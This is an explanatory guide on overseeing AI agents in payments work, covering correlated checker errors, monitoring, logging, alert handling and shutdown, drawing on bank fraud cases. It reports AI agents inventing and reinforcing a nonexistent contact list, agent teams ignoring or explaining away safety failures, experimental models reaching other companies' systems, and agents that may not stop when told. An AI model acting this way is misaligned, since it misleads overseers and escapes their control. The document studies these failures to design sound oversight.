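Two checkers that each miss 10% of bad actions both miss 1% (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01) if their misses are independent, and more if they tend to miss the same ones. A correlation, written ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 when the two sets of misses are unrelated and, for checkers with equal miss rates, 1 when the sets are identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for two checkers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

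Both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the share of bad actions that both checkers would miss if their errors were independent. Each square root is a standard deviation, which measures how much a checker's results vary from one action to the next. Here both are √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.3. With a correlation of 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045. Adding p₁p₂ = 0.01 gives 0.055, so both checkers miss 55 out of 1,000 bad payments, compared with 10 if their errors were independent.

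The second checker in this example catches 90% of all bad payments but only 45% of those the first one missed. A firm that tests it on a general collection of bad payments will measure the 90%. The firm needs to know the 45%, so it should test a checker on the mistakes the invoice agent actually makes.

Correlation between checkers' misses raises the combined miss rate by a larger factor when the checkers are good. If two checkers each miss 1% of bad actions and their misses are independent, one bad action in 10,000 gets past both. With a correlation of 0.25, about 26 in 10,000 do.

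### How strongly models' errors correlate

The available measurements come from test questions with known answers, not from payments. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 freely downloadable models judge whether statements were true. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine vendors on exam questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on judging how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The last column below applies the formula to each result.

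| Measurement | Task | Average correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false statements | 0.25 | 3.3% |
| Chen, different vendors | Harder exam questions | 0.38 | 4.4% |
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Chen, different vendors | Mixed, mostly easier questions | 0.46 | 5.1% |

Buying the checker from a different vendor helps only a little. For models from the same vendor, Chen's correlations were 0.40 on the harder questions and 0.53 on the mixed ones. At a 10% miss rate, changing vendors would therefore reduce joint misses from 4.6% to 4.4% on the harder questions and from 5.8% to 5.1% on the mixed ones.

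Gorbett and colleagues found much the same when they used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so a firm learns much more by testing the two models it plans to use than by looking at who made them.

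Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth by dividing the number of judges by 1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation. For nine judges this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, and the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel. But Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, and some of the questions divide people too, so a wrong answer in this study is less clearly an error than a payment to the wrong account.

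*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on a benchmark of legal questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Chen also tested 67 models on competition mathematics, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems. That is more than twice as many shared failures as the correlations between pairs predicted, so the formula for two checkers can't safely be applied to a large panel.

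Most of these models are older than the best ones now available. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A checker's confidence is also a poor guide to whether it is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, although the test was exploratory and covered only 46 questions.

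A firm can find some of the mistakes two models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a statement and its opposite separately. If both models accept both statements, both must be wrong about the false one. A firm could ask each model whether an invoice matches its order and then, in a fresh session, whether it differs. On three of the test sets, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, after a correction for their tendency to answer yes. It can't expose the rest, where both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

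### When both read the same false record

Two AI systems with nothing in common can still agree on something false if they both read it in the same place. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. It asked a Claude model to look up the list, and the Claude model created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

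The error spread even though the models came from different vendors. Likewise, if a fraudster got a new account number into the firm's supplier file, the invoice agent and the checking agent would both approve the payment, whatever models they run on.

The checking agent therefore needs at least one source that neither the invoice agent nor anyone supplying it can edit, such as a delivery record from the warehouse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends labelling shared files to show which agents generated and which someone has verified. It also recommends hiding agents' answers from one another until each has answered, because language models tend to move towards an apparent consensus. Like the payments supervisor, the checking agent should see the invoice agent's explanation last.

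### When a request approves itself

Kovrr, a vendor, points out that a person can't approve their own request, but agents can "by routing through each other." Suppose the invoice agent receives a £9,000 invoice with no matching order. It asks the purchasing agent for one. The purchasing agent treats this as a legitimate request from finance and creates an order from the invoice details. The checking agent finds that the invoice and order match and approves the payment. The log shows three agents each doing its job, but the order used to justify the payment exists only because the invoice agent requested it.

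Authority can pass unintentionally from one agent to the next in a chain, even when nobody asks for approval. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?* gives the example of an assistant that uses one agent to analyse a financial report and another to email the highlights to three people. Nobody explicitly authorized the email agent to read the report. The logs may show that one service called another, but not whether anyone permitted the delegation.

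The remedy is to trace each piece of evidence to its origin. If the trail from an approval back to the original request includes no person or outside record, the approval is based only on the request itself. In the example, the checking agent should reject any order created after the invoice arrived, unless a buyer in the purchasing department confirms it. It should also reject evidence that the invoice agent asked another agent to produce.

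An engineer who can edit both agents doesn't need a chain to defeat the check, so agents under one person's control count as one party in the conflict matrix. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* suggests that small teams use separate keys or an outside service where they can't have separate departments. In the three-person firm, the operations manager runs the invoice agent, so the bookkeeper should hold the only login to the checker. A shared administrator account on the cloud platform would undo this separation, and such an account is easy to forget.

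### When every agent leaves the problem to another

Checkers can also fail because none of them is responsible for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models and twelve tasks. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and another was to build a system that recommends news articles. The other ten were consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

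In each of the two software tasks, the agents could not meet both the safety goal and the business goal. The sepsis software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but treating enough patients to catch 95% would have cost more. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up, and Srinivasan and colleagues took the single agent's choice as the standard.

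In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. When teams ran on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, their software's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than that of software written by a single agent. With two older models, the gap was five points or less. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from tests of a single agent.

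Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, the same effect that makes human checkers rely on one another. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software and notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. These differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The evidence on the news task was weaker. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts, so this part of the study relies on an AI checker from the same family as the agents.

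Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. A group chat helped some models, but not reliably. They also had agents review each other's work, gave each coder its own reviewer, and had the manager approve every part. None of these reliably helped, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. These results suggest that adding approvals may not be enough to fix a team of agents.

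It worked better for the manager to name one coding agent as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system. The most reliable remedy combined this lead with a safety specification, which the manager wrote and shared before dividing up the work. The specification alone helped only modestly. It seems to have made the agents' individual decisions more cautious without making them test the whole system more often. For one model, Opus 4.6, even the combination closed only part of the gap on the news task.

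For payments, an organization should let the safety lead stop a transaction and send it back, but not edit it. The lead in the software tasks had more power than this. It could change any file in the project, so it could build part of the system and then approve its own work. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the narrower role on those tasks. Their closest test was in the consulting tasks, where an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation had authority over the team. They report this result in detail for only one model. With that model, the team's proposals scored better on ethics than a single agent's.

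### What AI checkers do well

AI checkers are still useful because they don't tire and can review every payment instead of a sample. In Anthropic's test with paid professionals, the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did.

An AI checker that reads every payment can find more errors than a person who reviews a sample, even if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agents. In the busier firm described earlier, the agents make 300 payments a day below £500. If 1% are wrong, that is three a day. A person who reviews a random tenth and catches 90% of the errors in it will find about one wrong payment every four days. An AI checker that reads all 300 but catches only 45% of the errors will find five times as many, or more than one a day.

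A firm can also measure an AI checker's error rate much more precisely than a human checker's. If an AI checker misses 10% of bad payments, a test on 2,000 of them will usually estimate that rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. Few firms could slip more than 50 false payments into a human supervisor's queue, and at the same miss rate, a test of that size has a margin of about eight points. The firm can repeat the large test overnight whenever the AI checker changes. However, the result covers only the kinds of error in the test, and a fraudster will look for others.

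### Rules, another model or a person

An organization can choose fixed rules in software, a different vendor's model or a person as the second party, and they catch different things.

| Second party | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Payments over a limit, repeated invoice numbers, recently changed bank accounts | A plausible invoice for work nobody did |
| Another vendor's model | A description that doesn't fit the order, some of the first model's misreadings | Mistakes both models make, false records, persuasive wording |
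| A person | Facts outside the systems, such as a supplier's denial on the phone | Errors late in a long queue or behind a misleading screen |

Fixed rules should check each payment before a model does. They cost little to run and give the same answer every time, and persuasive text on an invoice cannot override them. Jing notes that models and rules have complementary weaknesses. A model may recognize a forbidden action that someone has rephrased to get past a rule, but text that merely sounds like authorization can cause it to approve one. The model should therefore be able to stop a payment that the rules allow but never release one that the rules refuse. Jing suggests combining models and rules but did not test the combination.

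Anthropic acknowledges that any probabilistic check will miss something, and it has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what its own agents can reach.

If an organization made 400 payments a day, rules and a second model could check all of them. A person would review the 20 largest and any the model stopped, because human attention is most useful on payments that are large or in doubt. If the model stopped 3%, the person would have at most 12 more payments to review. At three minutes each, the whole review would take about an hour and a half.

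### Which duties should stay with people

There are good reasons to keep some duties with people, even though they are often no better than AI systems at spotting errors in routine checks. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* treats an audit agent's finding as a claim that needs its own evidence. If a third AI system checks the second, its finding needs evidence too, so the checks have to end with someone who can look outside the systems. The same paper leaves binding decisions, legal accountability and the final acceptance of risk with human officers or the legal entity.

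People should set an agent's mandate, grant its credentials and approve any change that widens its powers. A person other than the owner of the agent under review should choose the checking system and its test cases. When the two systems disagree about a payment, a person should settle it, because a third model may make the same error as one of them. People should also run investigations, since the checking system may have contributed to the failure.

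Large payments and other actions that are hard to undo should keep a human approver too, who can phone the supplier. AI systems under separate control can handle matching invoices, comparing ledgers with bank statements and taking a first look at alerts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* still recommends reserving a share of decisions for people, because reviewers who never do the work lose the skill to judge it. For example, a payments supervisor who matches ten ordinary invoices by hand each week will be better prepared to judge an invoice on which the two systems disagree.

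## Keeping records, following up alerts and stopping the agent

Every check on an agent relies on records, and a check has little value if the agent or its owner supplied those records. Banks learned this about human traders after losing large sums.

### How Allfirst checked a trader against his own figures

In February 2002, Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks, discovered that its currency trader John Rusnak had lost $691.2 million. The *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, 2002) describes how he hid losses from about 1997, when he bet wrongly on the Japanese yen.

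Rusnak recorded fake currency options, which are contracts that give their holder the right to buy or sell a currency at a fixed price. In each pair he entered, Allfirst supposedly sold one option to a bank in Tokyo or Singapore and bought another from the same bank for the same price, so no money had to move. The sold option expired that day and disappeared from the books, while the bought option ran for weeks and stayed on the books as a valuable asset, which concealed the losses on his real trades.

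Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade with the other bank, but the back-office employee who handled Rusnak's trades did not confirm these pairs. Rusnak apparently argued that there was no need because no cash changed hands. Confirming them would also have meant phoning Asia in the middle of the night.

The bank's policy also required staff to value trades at exchange rates from a source independent of the traders. But in 2000 a risk control analyst set up a system that sent the daily rates from Rusnak's Reuters terminal to his personal computer, and then to a database the whole department used. The analyst explained that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a separate data feed to the back office. A colleague who reviewed the arrangement wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure", and added that a trader could manipulate the rates.

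In spring 2001 she and her successor asked Rusnak for the spreadsheet. They saw immediately that the cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies he traded most, got their rates through his computer rather than directly. Allfirst fixed the problem that October, 14 months after she had first noticed it. Nobody checked whether Rusnak had changed the rates. He had, and he seems to have stopped only around the time the two analysts obtained the spreadsheet.

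Rusnak's computer also supplied figures for his value at risk. The employee who calculated it used a spreadsheet that included trades Rusnak said he had made late in the day. These false trades made his position look smaller. AIB's staff later sampled 58 days and found such trades on 52 of them. Comparing the figures with the next day's trading records would have exposed him.

A small sample of the wrong items can also falsely reassure auditors. In August 2000, auditors tested whether the back office had confirmed 25 transactions. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were false, but the sample included only one currency option, which was genuine. Testing three options would have given the auditors about an 86% chance of finding a false one.

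The investigators called their report preliminary because they had only about 30 days and Rusnak refused to speak to them. They concluded that no single weakness caused the whole loss. For example, the $10,000 data feed would not have exposed the invented options, but a phone call to Tokyo would have. Going without the feed and not making the call both broke the rule that a checker's data must not come from the party under review or pass through anything that party can change.

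### Which agent acted, and for whom

To apply this rule to agents, an organization first needs to give each agent its own identity and credential, and each running copy a number. Suppose the invoice agent and the agent that maintains supplier records both use an account called "finance-bot". If finance-bot changes a supplier's bank details and then pays that supplier, nobody can tell from the log whether one agent did both. An agent should never use an employee's login, because the log would then record the agent's actions as the employee's.

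The firm also needs a register that links each identity to a responsible person. For the invoice agent, it would list the head of accounts payable as owner, the automation engineer as builder, the approved version's digest and the current mandate. The access administrator should keep the register, because an owner who could edit it could reassign responsibility for a troublesome agent to someone else. When an owner leaves, the agent's credential should stop working until another person accepts responsibility. If an agent creates another agent, the new one needs its own entry under the same owner.

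*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* lists what a minimal log record should contain, including the event, who acted, which policy version applied, the time and a reference to the previous record. The table adapts that list to one payment by the invoice agent.

| Field | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Event number | 20417, after 20416 | Logging service |
| Agent | Invoice agent, copy 3 | Credential used for the payment |
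| Responsible person | Head of accounts payable | Register |
| Mandate | Version 7 | Register |
| Action | £4,200 to supplier 311, with the full account number | Payment system |
| Approval | Payments supervisor, 10.04 | Approval system |
| Reason | The invoice matches order 1187 | The agent |

Only the reason comes from the agent. It may show an investigator what the agent misread, but it isn't evidence that the payment was right.

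The agent, its owner and the engineer who builds it should not be able to alter the log. In the large firm, the risk function could run the logging service and let agents add records but not change or delete them. Each record can also contain a digest of the one before it, so that editing an old record breaks the chain from that point on. But deleting the most recent records leaves the rest of the chain intact, so the firm should send the latest digest to an outsider, such as its accountant, every day.

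A digest shows that a stored record hasn't changed, and a signature shows which key signed it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* points out that neither shows that the record is true or that the log contains every event. If Rusnak's invented options had been entered in a log like this, the log would have preserved them without showing that they were false.

### Records that go missing

A log can also lose records by accident. Jing's test of separated duties included a log of every decision, and records disappeared without warning when several programs wrote to the log at once. The loss was 9.66% with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. The same log was complete when the system handled one action at a time.

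Jing fixed this by making each writer lock the file before adding a record and wait until the computer had stored it. No records were lost in five tests at each number of writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. That delay is too small to matter for an agent that makes a few hundred payments a day. Jing also found that the software reading the log skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so a firm needs a separate check that counts them.

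The percentages come from one program on one computer. The share of records a firm loses would depend on how often its agents write at the same moment, and a good database would probably prevent the problem. But a firm that tests its log with one agent and then runs eight could lose a third of its records without knowing it, so it should test with as many agents as it runs at the busiest time of day.

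To measure what is missing, a firm needs a list of what the log ought to contain. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* gives a simple formula:

C = M ÷ N

Coverage is the percentage of expected events that the firm finds in its log. If the bank statement shows 100 payments and the log contains 91 of them, coverage is 91%. The expected number must come from somewhere other than the log, because a firm that used the log's own 91 records as the expected total would calculate 100%, however many records it had lost. Even 100% coverage applies only to the kinds of event the firm checks for, so a firm that checks only payments won't notice that changes to supplier details are missing.

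### Reconciling an agent's actions with outside records

For payments, the treasury analyst should compare the approvals, the payment log and the statement that the bank sends directly. Each kind of mismatch suggests a different problem.

| Approval | Payment log | Bank statement | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A difference in the amount or account number |
| No | Yes | Yes | A payment that got past the approval step |
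| Yes | No | Yes | A lost record, or a payment from outside the normal system |
| No | No | Yes | A route to the bank that nobody is watching |
| Yes | Yes | No | A rejected or delayed payment, or a false log entry |

A payment that appears only on the bank statement is the most worrying, because no internal record would have revealed it. A firm that only checks its own log entries against the statement will miss such payments, so the analyst also has to check each payment on the statement against the log.

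All three records can match even when the payment was for work that nobody did. Detecting such a payment requires a fourth record, such as a delivery note from the warehouse or a statement of account from the supplier.

Agents that don't handle money need outside records other than bank statements. For a coding agent, this can be the cloud provider's activity log, provided neither the agent nor its builder can edit the log or switch it off. For an agent that writes to customers, it can be the mail server's list of sent messages. Some actions, such as changing an internal document, leave no record outside the firm. In those cases, the best available substitute is a daily copy of the document that someone else controls.

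Records of agents' work can contain bank details and personal information, so keeping all of it for years is itself a risk. The log can often store an invoice's digest and a reference to the invoice instead of the invoice itself. The digest is useless for an investigation without the original, so both need the same retention period.

### Société Générale's 74 alerts

Good records help only if someone acts on them. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, worked on a desk where traders normally offset each purchase with a matching sale. From 2005 he made unauthorized bets on share prices and stock market indices, and entered false trades in the opposite direction so his positions appeared balanced. In January 2008 his bets reached €49 billion. Closing them cost the bank €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his hidden 2007 profit of €1.5 billion.

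*Mission Green* (2008), the final report by Société Générale's internal inspectors, counts 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. It defines an alert as any email exchange about the trades that involved control staff and revealed an anomaly. Of the 74 alerts, 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked and 10 had no established link. The inspectors' interim findings, in Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), list 75 alerts and do not sort them by their link to the fraud. The final report revised the counts for three of the controls.

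| What the control examined | Alerts | How staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk | 25 | Blamed recurring problems with recording trades, notified Kerviel and his managers, and made sure the figures returned to normal |
| Differences between trading and accounting records | 13 | Accepted Kerviel's explanations and corrections, even improbable ones; managers who heard about them did not react |
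| Differences between trading and back-office systems | 10 | Did not verify what Kerviel told them or inform a superior |
| Changes in accounting balances | 7 | Checked only that internal data explained the balances |
| Details of new trades | 6 | Did not verify what Kerviel told them or inform a superior |
| Trades with the bank's own subsidiary | 5 | Accepted an error in the counterparty's name as the cause |
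| Five other controls | 8 | Mostly settled the immediate discrepancy; one alert led to the discovery |

Some of these anomalies were obvious. In May 2007, staff found a trade due to mature on a Saturday. The next month, accountants found differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's figures and those of its subsidiary. They asked the operations department for an explanation, as their procedure required, but did not tell their own managers.

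The inspectors found only three cases in which control staff had failed to follow a procedure. The procedures mostly required staff to resolve discrepancies, and Kerviel removed the discrepancies by cancelling or changing a false trade when someone asked about it. He also forged seven emails to support his explanations, and varied his false trades so that he rarely had to deal with the same control staff.

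Staff sometimes thought they had an independent answer when they didn't. In July 2007, the middle office asked Kerviel's trading assistant about a discrepancy. The assistant belonged to the operations division and did not report to the traders, but he asked Kerviel and passed on the reply unchanged. The inspectors left it to the courts to decide whether the assistant knew about the fraud.

The bank also had no control over cancelled or modified trades. Kerviel could enter a false trade and remove it before anyone sought confirmation. He also removed false accounting adjustments before the monthly check, in one case within a day. Organizations should therefore report an agent's cancelled, corrected and repeated payments separately, and run some checks at times that nobody who controls the agent can predict.

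The count of 74 reflects some hindsight. The inspectors searched for warnings about one man they already knew was responsible, while staff had seen the warnings one at a time, in several departments, among other recording problems. It would be unfair to expect any one employee to have uncovered the fraud from a single email, but nobody had the job of putting the alerts together.

The bank handled an outside warning the same way. In November 2007, the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank about Kerviel's trading and mentioned a purchase of 6,000 futures contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. The compliance department obtained Kerviel's explanation and sent it to his manager to verify, but the manager did not react to the figures.

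### The alert that Kerviel could not cancel

The last alert came on 7 January 2008, when the bank's risk system showed such a large exposure to a small broker that staff suspected an error. Kerviel had named the broker as the counterparty to eight false trades. Staff forwarded the alert the next day without stating the amount, and a member of the traders' support team asked Kerviel to explain. She later admitted that she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, the exposure disappeared from the system, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

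On 15 January, accountants calculating how much capital the bank needed found the same eight trades. They were using data that had reached them on 8 January, before Kerviel cancelled the trades. The support team told them about the cancellation, but the trades still affected the year-end figures, so the accountants kept asking about them. Over the next three days, Kerviel gave several explanations and then named a different bank as the true counterparty. On Friday 18 January he produced a forged email from that bank. A manager suggested phoning a contact there on Saturday, and the call revealed that the trade did not exist.

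Twelve days passed between the first alert and the phone call, and Kerviel kept adding to his position until the eleventh of those days. A call on 8 January would probably have made the loss much smaller. The second alert stayed open because the accountants had a copy of the data that Kerviel couldn't change, and because they couldn't finish a figure of their own without an answer.

An agent can clear an alert in the same way without intending to deceive. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier and triggers an alert, it may cancel the entry and create a corrected one because it is instructed to fix errors. The alerting system should therefore save a copy of the records as they were when the alert went off, and keep the alert open after the anomaly disappears.

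### A procedure for an alert

Most alerts will be false. An analyst who assumes that each one is a recording error will usually be right, which is why people stop taking alerts seriously. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a check flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 2% of the good ones. At 400 payments a day, the check raises about eight alerts, and only one in 23 concerns a real fraud.

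If a second check with the same error rates also flags the payment, and the two checks err independently, the chance that the payment is fraudulent rises from about 4% to 67%. A firm can see this only if the same person receives both alerts. At Société Générale, alerts went to at least ten teams. The bank says that after the fraud there, it set out to improve how information reached other units and the right level of management.

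In the large firm, every alert about the invoice agent should go to the operational risk analyst or a named deputy. A group mailbox isn't enough, because alerts can go unread, as 97 emails did at Knight Capital. Splitting the follow-up between departments is also dangerous. Rusnak once exceeded Allfirst's $100 million credit limit with UBS by $86 million, and the records attributed it to "trader error". The risk control staff and the credit staff each believed their job was to report the breach and the other group would investigate it.

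The alert should include the amount of money involved, the agent's identity and any other alerts about that agent, its owner or the supplier in the past 90 days. The analyst first decides whether to stop the agent, and can then ask the owner or the engineer what happened. They often know, but the analyst should use their answer only to decide what to check. To close the alert, the analyst needs evidence from someone who doesn't control the agent.

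| Alert | Explanation | Evidence needed to close it |
|---|---|---|
| New bank account just before a payment | The supplier sent the details by email | A call to the supplier on a number already on file |
| Payment missing from the log | The logging service was down | The bank's record of the credential used, and a matching approval |
| Two payments for one invoice | The second corrects the first | The supplier's statement of account |
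| Payment attempt at night | The engineer was running a test | The installer's record and the bank's list of attempted payments |

The analyst has to obtain this evidence directly. When Allfirst's back office questioned twelve of Rusnak's options, he left twelve written confirmations on an employee's desk. He had made them on his computer with copied logos and kept them in a file named "fake docs". The back office thought they looked false and insisted on phoning the banks in Asia. Rusnak promised to supply a broker's phone number but never did. The analyst should therefore never take a supplier's phone number from the agent, the owner or the disputed invoice.

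The analyst may close an alert alone if it involves less than, say, £1,000 and the evidence explains it fully. For larger amounts, a second person from outside accounts payable and engineering should read the evidence and agree. The owner, the engineer and whoever approved the payment may never close it. The head of risk should take over if any of these conditions applies:

- The amount is above £10,000, the invoice agent's limit for one payment.
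- The alert is still open after one working day.
- The analyst doesn't understand the explanation, or the explanation changes.
- It is the third alert in 30 days about the same agent, owner or supplier.
- Someone puts pressure on the analyst to close it.

The amounts and times are illustrations, but the third condition would have applied at Société Générale on 8 January. The last condition would have applied at Allfirst, where Rusnak's manager warned that the back office would lose jobs if Rusnak left.

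A senior person can also ask the wrong colleague. In May 2001, someone in the market told AIB that Allfirst was trading very heavily in currencies. Michael Buckley of AIB phoned Allfirst's treasurer, who was in charge of both the traders and the staff who checked them. The treasurer said daily turnover averaged $159 million. This satisfied AIB, but turnover in the following weeks was at least three or four times as much. If an alert concerns the head of a department, the question should go to someone outside it who can get the figure from the banks it trades with.

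In the three-person firm, alerts go to the bookkeeper. The director closes any alert about supplier details that the bookkeeper entered, and the outside accountant closes any alert about a payment that the director approved. The accountant should also receive an automatic copy of every alert, because the bookkeeper may find it hard to question an employer.

These controls don't work for an agent that nobody monitors. In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. OpenAI wrote the same month that it now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

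### Who can stop an agent

In the large firm, the operational risk analyst, the payments supervisor and the automation engineer can each stop the invoice agent alone, without the consent of its owner, the head of accounts payable. Asking for consent takes time, and the owner may have caused the problem or may want to keep the agent running to pay invoices and meet targets.

The owner's estimate of what a stop would cost may be wrong too. In January 2002, Allfirst's treasurer was worried about Rusnak and asked the trader's manager what it would cost to close his positions. The manager estimated $500,000 if they were closed immediately, or $300,000 over a few weeks. The treasurer later said he chose to close them over about two weeks. The actual loss was more than a thousand times the higher estimate, which presumably relied on the books that Rusnak had falsified.

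Stopping an agent by mistake usually does much less harm than stopping it too late. In the busier firm described earlier, agents make 300 small payments a day without individual approval. These total £60,000, or £7,500 an hour over an eight-hour day. If the analyst waits four hours for the owner to come out of a meeting, the agents pay out £30,000. If the analyst stops the agents for those four hours and turns out to be wrong, 150 suppliers get small payments half a day late.

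An agent that orders medicines for a hospital or keeps a power supply stable may do more harm by stopping than by continuing with a minor fault. For such agents, the mandate should define a reduced mode, such as repeating yesterday's standard order, that anyone allowed to stop the agent can choose instead. People can also abuse their ability to stop an agent, for example to delay payment to a rival's company, so the log should record who stopped it and why, and someone should review the reason afterwards. Nobody should be punished for a reasonable but mistaken stop.

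Stopping an agent means cutting off its access, because the agent may not follow an instruction to stop. The analyst should first hold any payments waiting at the bank, then disable the agent's credential, then shut down every running copy and any agents it created. Each agent should have its own account, because if five agents share one, disabling it stops all five, and people will hesitate to do that over a doubtful alert. Before anyone repairs the agent, the investigator needs a copy of its memory, instructions and recent inputs. The engineer should not rush to install an older version, since that is how Knight Capital's staff spread their fault to seven more servers.

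### How US banks responded in 2026

Several US banks tightened their controls on AI agents in 2026 after experimental OpenAI models gained access to systems at other companies, including the AI startup Hugging Face. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026) reports that several banks set up internal teams to examine their own systems. Some banks were separating their agents from critical systems and improving their ability to detect and stop harmful activity.

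According to one source, banks were limiting how long agents can work, keeping passwords and records out of the agents' reach, and preparing backup plans in case they have to shut an agent down. They were also restricting agents' credentials, separating test environments from daily operations, and including agents in the programmes that manage employees' identities and access.

Reuters relied on unnamed sources and gave no figures, so it is unclear how many banks had taken each step or how well the steps worked. The steps do address weaknesses that the older cases exposed. Keeping records out of an agent's reach follows the rule that Allfirst broke. A limit on working time stops the agent even if nobody notices a problem. For the invoice agent, a firm could issue a credential that expires every evening and have the analyst renew it each morning after reviewing the open alerts.

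### Keeping the work going and restarting

People will hesitate to stop an agent if nobody else can do its work. Suppose the large firm's invoice agent handles 100 invoices a day and a clerk needs six minutes for each. Two clerks would need five hours each to do them all by hand. But if only 20 are urgent, one clerk can handle those in two hours while the rest wait. The firm therefore needs a daily list of urgent payments that staff can read when the agent is off, and at least one clerk with the access and training to make those payments.

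The usual separation of duties still applies while the agent is stopped, so the clerk prepares payments and the payments supervisor approves them. Staff should practise on the manual system a few times a year. The employee who credited $81 trillion at Citigroup was using a back-up screen that the bank rarely needed.

Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. In spring 1999, after complaints from the back office, Allfirst's treasurer barred Rusnak from the accounts through which he did much of his trading. He soon got them back on the condition that his managers review every trade and the reasons for it. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz found no evidence that they ever did so.

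The owner and the risk function must both sign off on a restart, because any widening of the agent's powers needs two signatures. Both should see the outside evidence that closed the alert, and any change to the agent has to go through the normal release steps before the restart. If the restart depends on a condition, such as a person reviewing every payment for two weeks, the analyst should receive those reviews each day and stop the agent again if they stop arriving.

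## Who is accountable and who audits

Suppose the invoice agent pays £9,000 for work nobody did, and the firm can't recover the money. The automation engineer built the agent to its specification. The finance systems manager approved a version that had passed its tests. The payments supervisor saw an invoice that matched an order, and the operational risk analyst received no alert. Each of them can show that they carried out their own step correctly. Dividing the duties made the theft harder, but it also gave each of them a reason to think, as the managers at Barings did, that someone else was responsible for the loss.

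### One named person for each activity

After the 2008 financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Partly to stop this, Parliament introduced the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. Regulators approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map of who is responsible for what, so that gaps and overlaps are visible.

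A regulator can penalize a bank's senior manager if it proves that the bank broke a rule in an activity the manager was responsible for, and that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The tasks within the activity stay divided even though one manager is accountable for all of them. A chief operating officer can be accountable for payments without being able to enter or approve them, and it is better if they can do neither.

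An executive can be held accountable even when another company does the work, as happened at TSB, a British bank. In April 2018 TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer platform run by SABIS, a company in the same banking group. The platform failed, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time, £81,620. SABIS had confirmed in writing that it expected to be ready, but the PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to make sure TSB tested that assurance. TSB had already paid a fine of £48.65 million.

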